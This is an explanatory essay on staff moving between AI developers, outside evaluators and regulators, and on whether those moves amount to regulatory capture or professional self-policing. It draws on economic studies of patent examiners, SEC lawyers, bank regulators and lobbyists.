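# Personnel movement between AI developers, evaluators and regulators: self-policing or regulatory capture

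## Who moves, and what capture and self-policing mean

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Economists and lawyers have studied it mostly in older fields such as finance, defence and patents, where officials take jobs with firms they once supervised and executives take posts in government. In artificial intelligence, staff now leave the companies that build advanced models for the organisations that test them, officials leave government for the companies, and campaigners and researchers move among all of these. One hope is that these moves are forming a profession whose members carry standards from job to job and enforce them on one another, but there is also a fear that the companies will end up with overseers who serve them.

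### The groups and the routes between them

Four groups exchange staff. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train advanced AI models. Evaluators are outside, non-governmental organisations that test developers' models or examine their safety practices. Government bodies write and enforce rules and buy AI systems, and some also test models. The main testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Civil society includes the campaign groups, think tanks, university centres and foundations that argue about what the other three groups should do.

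The best-known moves are from government to companies. Katrina Mulligan, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, now heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). The Revolving Door Project is an American watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence over the executive branch. People also move from industry into government. David Sacks, who co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in AI companies, became President Trump's AI and crypto "czar", according to the group's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

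Sacks may also have held two posts at once. He served as a special government employee, a status that lets a person keep outside work while serving the government for up to 130 days a year. The Revolving Door Project points out that he kept the status until March 2026, well over 130 days after his appointment. But the limit applies to days worked, so the length of his tenure alone does not prove he exceeded it.

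In a secondment, a person works temporarily at another organisation, often while the original employer keeps paying them. One policy expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described a similar arrangement in which an outside party, sometimes a company, funds posts inside government.

Some moves link government and AI developers through a third organisation. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, now co-leads RAISE US, a worker-retraining nonprofit that has both OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. A contested case involves moves into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a White House technology adviser in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny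 and the staff had ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor had funded. Those ties link them to Anthropic only indirectly, through the nonprofit and the investor, and people who share a worry about AI may well back the same policies without an investor's help.

Former officials also move into civil society, where they keep working on policy. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) describes the American Innovation Policy Forum, whose founder worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. Former senior officials advise the forum's fellows, who plan to brief lawmakers on AI.

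### Counting the moves

The best available count covers only moves from government to industry. On 3 August 2026 the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior members of the Biden administration who had moved to AI firms. The group searched for people who had worked in the executive branch and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. It judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

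"AI company" here covers nine categories, including chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups. A week later the Revolving Door Project's list had passed 100 names, and that same week the project widened the venture capital category to include other investment firms. OpenAI accounted for 22 of the names, Anthropic for 14 and Meta for 9. Those 45 people make up less than half the list, so "a hundred officials went to AI companies" does not mean that a hundred people joined the handful of firms that train the leading models.

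The group openly wants a future Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI firms out of high office, especially posts in AI policy and procurement. That aim explains why the list covers one party's officials moving in one direction and has no comparison group. The aim does not make any entry false, and the group invites corrections.

The tracker also has no denominator. Nobody can tell from it what share of senior Biden officials the 98 represent, how many of their colleagues went to banks, hospitals or universities, or whether earlier administrations sent fewer people to technology firms. In a study outside AI, described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo found that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms, or 7.7 per cent, had worked in government before taking their current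 jobs. Only 128 of them, about 2 per cent of all the directors and officers, had stayed in the sector they had worked on as officials. A count of all former officials in business can therefore be about four times the count of those working in the sector they used to deal with. The study doesn't measure the share of officials who leave for industry, which a regulator worried about its own staff would want to know.

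A better count of job moves still wouldn't show whether they amount to capture or self-policing, because it would record where people work, not what they decided. The tracker's entries include a former State Department official who now manages Meta's child safety project and a former homeland security official who runs Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies. Their career histories don't show whether either of them, while in office, ruled on a matter that affected the later employer, whether the prospect of the job changed the ruling, or whether the company behaves better or worse for having hired them. The Revolving Door Project concedes that the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service pushed out some officials who might have stayed. Judging whether any of these moves did harm requires a definition of the harm.

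### What capture means

The classic account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state has a power to coerce that no firm has, and an industry can seek to use it to gain subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products, or fixed prices. A political party provides these benefits in exchange for votes and for resources such as campaign money, donated services and jobs for party workers. Ordinary voters put up little resistance because each loses only a little on any one measure, and following every measure would take more effort than the savings would justify.

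One of Stigler's tests used the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railways feared trucks most on short hauls. If railways shaped the rules, states with short rail hauls should have had tighter limits, and they did. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors together accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones.

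Careers play only a small part in this theory. Stigler guessed that industries reward legislators outside politics, for instance by sending business to a congressman's law firm. He ended by saying that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, would not change unless its political support changed and commissioners were rewarded "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article that made the idea famous.

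Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from its effects, which is the weakest part of his method. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Stigler's own school later softened the claim. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how Sam Peltzman kept Stigler's insight but made it less absolute. For example, the American bank rules of 2010 may have made banks safer, but their cost also drove many small banks out of business.

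Later writers disagree about how much the word should cover. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the economic literature, distinguishes a broad sense from a narrow one. In the broad sense, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms", a definition that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes in discussing technology companies. In the narrow sense, capture occurs when a regulated monopoly comes to manipulate the agency meant to control it. Neither sense fits AI well. The broad sense includes every successful lobbying visit, even one that improves a law. Much AI oversight so far consists of voluntary testing, whereas the narrow sense presupposes a monopoly and an agency with power over it.

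Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture in AI policy as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions are necessary, so a bad law that no company sought is a policy failure but not capture, and a good rule that a company persuaded a ministry to adopt is not capture either. The definition also reaches evaluators, because a company may influence academics, journalists or private overseers, who then influence government. An evaluator that goes easy on a developer therefore produces regulatory capture only once officials rely on its verdict and policy suffers.

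Most people who say "capture" in the AI debate mean Stigler's version, in which large companies welcome strict licences because small rivals cannot afford them. The 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly feared the reverse, weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Carpenter and Moss call this reverse case corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement made weaker than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time. They disagreed on whether the revolving door mattered yet, and several expected it to matter more once there were binding rules to interpret. Those views are more than two years old, and none of the interviewees then worked for a developer of such models.

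Groups other than industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI, observes that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies all stand to lose from the technology and could press such a regulator to protect them. Carpenter and Moss use "industry" as shorthand, and accept that a union or an activist group could also shape a rule to serve its own interests.

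Regulatory capture is industry influence that shifts policy or its enforcement from the public interest towards the industry's. Showing that it has happened is harder than defining it.

### What it takes to prove it

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who claims to have found capture. The claimant must set out a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could prove wrong. The claimant must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the claimant must give evidence that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

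The need for a model of the public interest matters in practice for AI, because experts differ on what regulation should achieve. Those in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 different goals. Harm prevention came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both pushed for faster federal permits for data centres. Someone who puts economic competitiveness first may see this as good policy, while someone who puts local communities first may see it as the start of capture. The two can't have a disagreement about evidence until each says which goal the rules should serve.

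Motive and timing alone do not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss recall a federal communications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, left to become a vice-president at a company the commission regulated. They write that capture "certainly seems plausible" in such cases, but compare them to a murder in which witnesses had heard the victim quarrel with his son, which is reason to investigate the son but not enough to convict him. Wei and colleagues report a similar sequence in AI. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI, though a company of its size might have had two anyway.

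The book's definition of capture may be too strict. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach's review in the New Rambler Review, calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that the editors themselves admit hardly any case meets it without controversy. Their best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, but even there they find the industry's intent hard to prove. They accept that their rule will miss some real cases, because they think false alarms are far more common.

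Definitions of capture differ on whether it requires intent. If officials came to see AI as developers do through friendship or admiration, and no company had planned this, Carpenter and Moss would not call the result capture. Wei and colleagues count shared identity, relationships and status among the mechanisms of capture, including cases where companies only take advantage of existing ties. The wider definition is more useful for AI because so many of the people involved trained and worked together, but the stricter one is better for judging how much a claim has proved. Without evidence of what a company did or meant to do, one can say only that the facts are consistent with capture.

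Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing the whole arrangement. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is much rarer. An AI testing body that missed some faults out of deference to developers could still be worth having.

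### What self-policing means

A self-policing norm is a standard of conduct that members of a profession or industry enforce on one another by penalizing those who break it. Such a norm has three requirements. The standard must be stated, or members cannot tell a breach from a difference of opinion. Breaches must be detectable, which in AI usually requires people who know how a company runs its tests and where it might cut corners. And violators must face a penalty, such as a lost job, a lost contract or a reputation that makes it harder to get hired elsewhere.

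Many AI companies meet the requirement of having a stated standard. Wei and colleagues mention Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments that developers made at the White House that year. Such a document is still only self-regulation if the company that wrote it also checks compliance and may revise it at will, because no peer can detect or penalize a breach. It can even contribute to regulatory capture. One interviewee worried that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation, so that the companies' existing practices become the starting point for the law.

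A norm can pass all three tests and still harm the public. If AI researchers agreed never to criticise a former employer, noticed when someone did, and refused to hire the offender, they would be policing one another effectively, but in the companies' favour. The tests show only that a norm has force, so judging whom it serves also means examining what it requires.

### A worked case

Suppose a researcher spends four years on a developer's safety team and then joins a government testing body. Nine months later she leads the test of her former employer's new model and reports no reason to hold it back. Is this regulatory capture, self-policing, or neither?

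The clearance alone is weak evidence of capture, because an impartial tester might well have cleared the model too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an impartial tester would clear 80 per cent of models and a captured one would clear all of them, and that an observer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this tester is captured. After one clearance, that estimate should rise only to about 24 per cent. But suppose a second team, with no ties to the developer, had failed the same model, and that an impartial tester would clear such a model one time in ten and a captured tester nine times in ten. If the tester cleared it, the estimate should rise from 20 per cent to about 69. To tell an honest clearance from a dishonest one, an observer needs facts that would differ between the two, such as the second team's result.

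If the explanation is expertise, her notes will include tests that an outsider would not have known to run. A team without her background will reach the same result when it repeats the work, and she will have applied the same thresholds to rival developers' models. The independent repeat is the strongest evidence, because a person who spends four years inside a company can also learn to overlook whatever the company overlooks.

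A finding of capture would need different evidence. The testing body's published threshold for dangerous behaviour, written before this AI model arrived, could serve as the model of the public interest. The shift would be a looser threshold for this one test, or a colleague's worrying result left out of the final report. To show action and intent, investigators would want something like a message in which the developer asked for the change, or a job offer made while the test was under way. Without such evidence, the looser threshold would not be enough to prove capture.

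Self-policing is hard to see when the tester does her job well, because a norm becomes visible when somebody breaks it. Suppose that two of the tests crashed and she left this out of her report. A colleague who came from a rival developer compares the logs with the body's written rules and finds the omission. The body withdraws the clearance, and evaluators and developers stop trusting her with such work. This case has a stated standard, detection by a peer and a penalty. If the colleague had noticed but kept quiet for the sake of a future job, there would have been no norm, even though the written rules were the same.

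Political control occurs when elected leaders or their staff direct an oversight body for their own ends. In this version, a minister wants the model on sale before a trade summit and tells the head of the testing body to approve it. The developer gains but asked for nothing, so this is not capture, which requires action by the industry. If it later emerges that the developer's lobbyist suggested the idea to the minister's office, and policy did move against the public interest, then the company captured the test through the minister's order. The tester's earlier career plays no part in either version.

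## How the prospect of a job changes an official's decisions

The tester in the worked case had already left a developer. Suppose instead that she works for the government and hopes to join one of the companies whose models she tests. Economists have two accounts of how that hope affects her work. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that officials are lenient with firms so that the firms will hire them. The human capital hypothesis is that officials work harder and are stricter, because future employers pay for visible skill. The main tests of these accounts come from outside AI and cover patent examiners, securities lawyers, banking regulators and the heads of American federal agencies.

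### One choice behind both hypotheses

The hypotheses make different assumptions about what employers want from a former official. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) draws on a 1995 model by the economist Y. K. Che, in which an official can develop technical expertise or build contacts at the agency. An official who expects firms to pay for expertise masters the rules and enforces them better, while one who expects them to pay for influence or past favours puts less effort into enforcement or is deliberately lenient. D. J. Salant suggested, also in 1995, that strict enforcement can signal an official's ability, because employers who can't observe it directly can look at her results.

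Whichever guess is right, she faces a single choice. Leniency pays if

The prospect of a job gives an official a financial incentive to be lenient when the expected gain from leniency exceeds the expected gain from displaying skill plus the expected penalty for leniency. Each expected gain is the rise in the chance of a job offer multiplied by the pay gap between that job and the official's current one.

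The pay gap is how much more the private job is worth to the official than the public one. The expected penalty is the probability that someone discovers her leniency, multiplied by the loss she would suffer if they did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private job is worth $400,000 more to an official than her current one. Going easy on a firm raises her chance of an offer by 5 percentage points, and strict, skilful work raises it by 2. The expected penalty for leniency is $10,000, for example a 2 per cent chance of losing $500,000. Leniency is then worth $20,000 to her. Strictness is worth $18,000, which is $8,000 from showing her skill plus the $10,000 penalty she avoids, so she goes easy. If skilful work raised her chance by 4 points instead of 2, strictness would be worth $26,000 and she would be strict, even though the pay gap and the employer were the same.

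A large pay gap doesn't by itself make officials lenient, because it increases the reward for skill as well as the reward for leniency. A bigger gap gives an official more reason to be lenient if leniency improves her chances of being hired more than skill does, and more reason to be strict if skill improves them more. In the first example, where leniency helps more, she would be strict if the gap were below about $333,000.

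The calculation leaves out conscience, and few officials would work it out explicitly. Even without a bargain with the firm, an official may avoid annoying people she will soon ask for a job. She also makes a new choice with each decision, so she can show off her skill in one case and be lenient in the next.

### Leniency among patent examiners

The closest test of this choice comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether to grant a patent and how much it will cover. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications on behalf of inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018; working paper, revised 2024) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. The examiners who left for these firms had decided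 7 per cent of the applications.

Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the law firms that later hired them, an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in a system that grants 63 per cent of applications overall. Some examiners are more generous than others and some firms file better applications, so Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how each examiner treated the firm that later hired them with how the same examiner treated other firms, and allowed for each firm's usual success rate. The office also allocates applications almost at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't pick out easy ones from a favoured firm.

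This could still have an innocent cause, since an examiner who happened to receive strong applications from a firm might approve them and also come to admire the firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by excluding the firm that hired the examiner and looking at its neighbours, which an examiner who wanted to work in that area would probably have considered too. With the fullest controls, examiners' grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the later employer's ZIP code than for firms in other cities.

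Officials were also more lenient when the job market was strong. Their extra grants to later employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 in years of strong growth. This suggests that job prospects influenced them, since firms hire more in a boom, while there is no obvious reason for officials' admiration of a firm to double. Tabakovic and Wollmann's earlier column, *Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, reported that the leniency disappeared in downturns, but in the 2024 revision it is smaller in weak years and still present.

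Another check uses where examiners went to university, which was settled before they made any decisions. Examiners who left tended to join firms near their old universities, and while in office they had granted more patents to firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed had not, so loyalty to a home region is an unlikely explanation.

The quality of the patents is the strongest evidence against the explanation that examiners' future employers simply submitted better inventions. Patents that examiners granted to firms that later hired them received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from other patents, whereas better inventions should have received more. The patents were also broader. Examination adds an average of about 65 words of limiting language to an application's shortest independent claim, and examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the firm later hired them. Citations are only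 a rough measure of quality, and the data on claims contain errors, but both results suggest leniency.

Yet the same examiners seem to have done better work than their colleagues when the applicant was not a firm they might join. The patents they granted in those cases drew roughly 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann are cautious about comparing groups of examiners, but the difference suggests that both hypotheses can be true of the same person, as Elisabeth Kempf also found among credit-rating analysts. An office that refused to hire such people might make more impartial decisions but worse ones overall.

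The pay gap was smaller than in the invented example. On 2024 figures, an examiner with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000, while patent agents without a law degree could expect $100,000 or more in most large cities and new patent attorneys as much as $160,000. A gap of that size can produce leniency only if the expected penalty is very small. If the gap is $50,000 and leniency raises the chance of getting the job by 3 percentage points, as in the first example, any expected penalty above $1,500 would deter it. The office seems to have imposed almost no penalty. Supervisors had to review every decision, but they had their own cases and output targets, and they mostly approved what junior examiners sent them.

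### Strictness among securities lawyers, bank regulators and agency heads

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to respond differently. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. When data collection ended, 196 still worked for the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms, and 37 had left for other employers.

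The researchers measured strictness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They didn't count wins, because 93 per cent of the cases settled and a settlement can be strict or lenient.

Lawyers who left for law firms in general differed little from everyone else, except that they obtained higher damages in the cases where the SEC collected any. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, where their experience should be worth most. A rise from the middle of the study's scale of specialisation to the 75th percentile was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. This fits the human capital hypothesis, which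 predicts that the lawyers with most to gain from showing their skill will be the strictest.

There were exceptions. The link between a specialist future employer and criminal proceedings was weaker for lawyers at the Washington headquarters, who had better access to senior officials. Defence firms that had hired many former SEC lawyers obtained lower damages for their clients, though this may reflect the lawyers' influence after they left the SEC. Lawyers who joined law firms were also less likely to charge a chief executive in their last year at the SEC. But deHaan and colleagues found no difference between the last year and earlier years among the 15 lawyers with cases in the sample from both periods.

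Lawyers who had come from a law firm were not clearly stricter or more lenient than others, although the records on this covered less than a third of the sample. By contrast, Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee found that some SEC staff who had come from industry to review company accounts scrutinized them less closely (*Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, McCombs School of Business).

Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes”*, examined how the study measured job incentives and oversight, and judged its limitations too great to allow meaningful conclusions. That judgement may be too harsh for a first look at a hard question, but both measures have weaknesses. The median SEC lawyer who joined a law firm went to one that had defended a single case in the sample, so the 28 per cent figure corresponds to an increase from roughly one case to two. Low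 damages may mean that the SEC lawyer was lenient, or that the company was too close to bankruptcy to pay.

A larger gap is that outsiders could not see the investigations the SEC dropped before filing charges, where leniency would be easiest to hide. deHaan and colleagues tried to get around this by studying scandals with heavy press coverage, in which the SEC had little choice but to act, and found no sign of softer outcomes. But *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024) cites work by Joseph Kalmenovitz and others which found that SEC attorneys filed more enforcement actions once they faced stricter limits on their next jobs. Some attorneys may therefore have been holding back before any case reached court.

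It's also unclear whether ambition made these lawyers tougher or they were already tough and therefore got better jobs. deHaan and colleagues controlled for an elite law degree, experience at the SEC and the likelihood of leaving. They also argue that the distinction matters little for policy, since the SEC gets strict enforcement either way. But it matters for deciding between the hypotheses, because if the lawyers would have been just as strict without the prospect of a private job, that prospect changed none of their decisions.

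Evidence from banking also favours the human capital account, though it is less informative about individual decisions. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used public CVs to trace the careers of federal and state banking regulators. More of them left for the private sector in booms. Flows into and out of regulation were both higher when enforcement was intense, although the outflow was smaller. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect departures to rise when enforcement was lax.

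Lucca and colleagues prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which people work for a regulatory agency partly to learn rules that private employers will later pay them to understand. Strict enforcement makes that knowledge more valuable. But the data don't show how any regulator treated any bank. A bank under strict supervision may urgently need people who know the rules, so it might hire a former regulator whether she had been strict or lenient.

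Agency heads have far more power than trial lawyers or patent examiners. Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. They give the sample size as roughly 500 in one passage and 1,338 in another. About 69 per cent had worked in the private sector before leading an agency, and 64 per cent did so afterwards. Agencies took 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year under heads who worked in the private sector both before and after than under other heads, and total penalties were 486 per cent higher. Duchin and Wang conclude that this fits poorly with regulatory capture.

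But more enforcement doesn't always serve the public. Agencies run by these revolving-door heads were also 45 to 60 per cent more likely to produce rules of above-median complexity, judged by length, binding words such as "must", and logical conditions. Duchin and Wang connect this with "bureaucratic capital", the idea that an official who makes rules harder to follow makes her knowledge of them more valuable. She would look strict on any count of fines, yet part of the benefit would go to her and to the firms that could afford to hire her.

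The comparison between heads also has problems. Presidents choose agency heads, and the revolving-door group was more Republican than the rest. A president who wanted tougher enforcement might have picked someone with private experience. Duchin and Wang control for lasting differences between agencies by comparing heads of the same agency, but the Department of Energy and the Federal Communications Commission had only revolving-door heads throughout the period, so this isn't possible for either. A head could also raise the total number of cases while sparing the one company she hoped to join, which wouldn't show up in the agency's totals.

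### Why the results differ

The patent and SEC studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the officials had different relationships with their future employers. Nearly all the examiners who left, and most of the lawyers, went to law firms. A patent firm files the application that the examiner decides, so it benefits immediately from a generous decision. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found no case of an SEC lawyer joining a firm that he had litigated against. Their data therefore can't show what an SEC lawyer would do if the future employer had a direct stake in the case. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested that situation with patent examiners.

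A law firm that specialises in SEC defence may benefit from a strict SEC, which sends it more clients, whereas an accused company wants fewer cases and smaller fines. A German study by Heese, summarised by Duchin and Wang, fits this reasoning. It found that companies faced fewer enforcement actions after they appointed serving regulators to their boards. SEC attorneys can also move to the plaintiffs' bar, the lawyers who sue on behalf of people with claims against companies (Platt, 2021). An official hoping for that job has little to gain from going easy on a defendant.

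The studies also differ in whether an official has to be strict to look skilful. In a court case, the lawyer's name appears on a public docket and opposing lawyers see her work first-hand. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that toughness in court may show talent, or that defence firms may hire prosecutors to avoid facing them again.

A patent examiner can look skilful while being lenient. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare her to an academic reviewer who sets out a paper's weaknesses in a sophisticated way and then dismisses them. Law firms can also read her responses to other firms' applications, so they learn little about her ability from one generous decision. In the choice set out earlier, she can therefore get the 5 points from leniency and keep some of the points from skill.

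An official's discretion affects how far they can act on either incentive. Junior examiners in practice decide alone. The SEC cases had more than two lawyers each on average, and Cox and Thomas (2019) found in *Revolving Elites* that SEC staff work closely together and have their work reviewed at several levels, which makes it much harder to do a firm a favour. Cox and Thomas worry more about the directors of the SEC's main divisions, who have more freedom to set the agenda. However, discretion doesn't determine the direction of the effect. Agency heads have plenty of discretion, and in Duchin and Wang's data the revolving-door heads enforced more.

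The patent study also best separates the influence of a hoped-for job from the selection of people who get one. It compares how the same examiner treats different firms and uses swings in hiring that no examiner could control, while the other studies compare different lawyers, states or agency heads. Leniency towards likely employers is therefore the best-established of these findings, but it comes from an office with weak supervision, where the future employer was a party to the decision. Tabakovic and Wollmann also could not measure whether the prospect of a private job had attracted abler people to the office or made examiners work harder.

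### The position of a government AI tester

There appears to be no study that links the findings of government AI testers to their later employers. Any prediction about these testers has to be based on the features of their job, and those features support conflicting predictions.

The greatest concern is the tester's likely future employer. Her skills are most valuable to the developers whose models she tests, so her position is more like the patent examiner's than the SEC lawyer's. Only a few companies train the leading models, so offending one could remove a large part of her job prospects. But she could also leave for an evaluator or a university, which might prefer someone known for finding faults. A tester who hopes to join one developer has a reason to go easy on that developer but not on its rivals.

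Whether strictness displays an official's skill depends on who sees the results. If she finds a way round a model's safeguards that the company's own staff missed, she has shown a skill the company would gladly pay for. The company would probably rather receive that finding in a private report before release than see it in a public one that delays the launch. She could therefore impress the company with a thorough private report and please it with a mild public summary. Readers who saw only the summary couldn't tell whether it was mild because the model was safe or because the test was shallow.

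Testers also have discretion that is hard to check. They decide which dangers to look for, how long to keep trying after the first attempts fail, and how serious a fault must be to go in the report. A fault that nobody looked for leaves no record, much like an SEC investigation that ended before anyone filed charges. Working in teams and reviewing one another's reports would limit what a single tester could do for a company. But the head of the testing body would still have the freedom that Cox and Thomas saw in SEC directors, because the head decides what the teams test. The expected penalty for leniency depends largely on whether a second team repeats the work.

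Separating selection from influence would be harder for AI than it was for patents, because there are far fewer decisions to compare. Suppose testers usually cleared 63 per cent of models, but cleared a developer's models 8.5 percentage points more often when they hoped to work there, as in the patent study's lower estimate. By the usual statistical standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm), a researcher would need roughly 475 verdicts on future employers' models and 475 on other models. A body that tested 30 models a year would take more than 30 years to produce that many verdicts.

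Ratings of individual faults would give a researcher more data than verdicts on whole models. If the testing body assigned testers to developers at random and recorded how serious each tester considered each fault, a researcher could later check whether testers who joined a developer had rated its faults as less serious than its rivals' faults. Faults in the same model aren't independent, so a hundred of them would provide less evidence than a hundred patent applications.

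## What people carry with them: contacts, skill and outlook

An official who gives no thought to her next job while in office may still be valuable to the company that eventually hires her, because she knows people in government, understands how it makes decisions and has picked up a way of looking at the industry. People who move from a company into government also bring contacts, skill and an outlook. Most of the research on what these are worth comes from lobbying, public contracts, nursing homes and finance. The evidence for AI consists of some individual hires, one set of interviews and one study of news stories.

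### Contacts

Clients may pay a former official for her contacts or her knowledge, and the two are hard to separate because she gained both in the same job. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated them in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), a study of Washington lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. When a senator leaves office, a former aide knows as much about tax law as before but has lost a contact in the Senate. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent when the senator they had worked for left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator was senior or sat on powerful committees.

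The 24 per cent is the share of revenue that depended on one politician. The rest isn't all payment for skill, since an aide also gets to know other senators and their staff. The study doesn't show that any law changed. Clients paid for access, and some may have got little in return.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, used campaign donations to identify which lobbyists had ties to which politicians, then tracked what the lobbyists worked on when those politicians changed committees. Lobbyists tended to follow the politician to the new subject. If they were selling expertise in health care, they should have stayed with health care when a senator moved from health to defence. Expertise also had some value, since politicians listened to some specialists from the opposing party, but lobbyists earned a more consistent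 premium for connections.

It is much harder to establish whether such access changes policy. Cox and Thomas describe rules that Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, proposed in 2012 to make money market funds less vulnerable to runs. She dropped the plan after three commissioners said they would not support it. Critics blamed former SEC staff who were lobbying for the investment industry, but Cox and Thomas accept that nobody can determine whether the revolving door was the cause. The three commissioners may simply have disagreed with her.

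### Inside knowledge

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), the broadest study of what companies gain from former officials, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018. About half the companies had at least one person in a top post who had worked for a federal agency. After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract in a given year was 74 to 87 per cent higher than it had been three or more years before the hire.

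A growing company might both hire more people and win more contracts, so Emery and Faccio compared each company's dealings with one agency against its dealings with others in the same year, and allowed for changes at the agency. This accounts for anything that affected the whole company or the whole agency, but not for a change in the relationship between the two. For example, a company may hire a naval official because it plans to sell more to the Navy. Emery and Faccio think companies tend to hire from an agency when they expect to do more business with it, so the hire may not have caused all of the increase.

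Emery and Faccio found no increase when the former official had been out of the agency for more than two years (the median in that group was 14 years). What former officials bring to these companies therefore seems to lose value over time. Emery and Faccio call it knowledge, but they use the word for both personal connections and technical understanding. Since both fade with time, their results can't show how much of the benefit came from skill.

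Some of the jobs might have been rewards for earlier favours. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, inflated the price of a lease of Boeing aircraft before joining the company, and went to prison for it. Companies in the study were 75 per cent more likely to win a contract in the year before they hired an official. But this pattern was no stronger for the most powerful officials, who had the most to offer, or just before elections, when officials had more reason to seek a deal. Companies might also have hired officials to help carry out contracts they had already won.

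The government paid for some of the companies' gains, so a former official's expertise can be real and still cost the public money. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after hiring a former official, and when they did, the price increases were 24 per cent larger. The increases were concentrated in the simpler contracts, which counts against the explanation that companies hired former officials for complicated projects, which often need renegotiating.

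The public may benefit when financial firms hire former regulators as executives. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in 2017 that firms became less risky after such appointments, at least partly because they did more to manage risk. That helps people outside the firm, since a bank's failure can hurt its customers and the wider economy. But a firm that had already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator to help, so the appointment may not explain all of the drop in risk.

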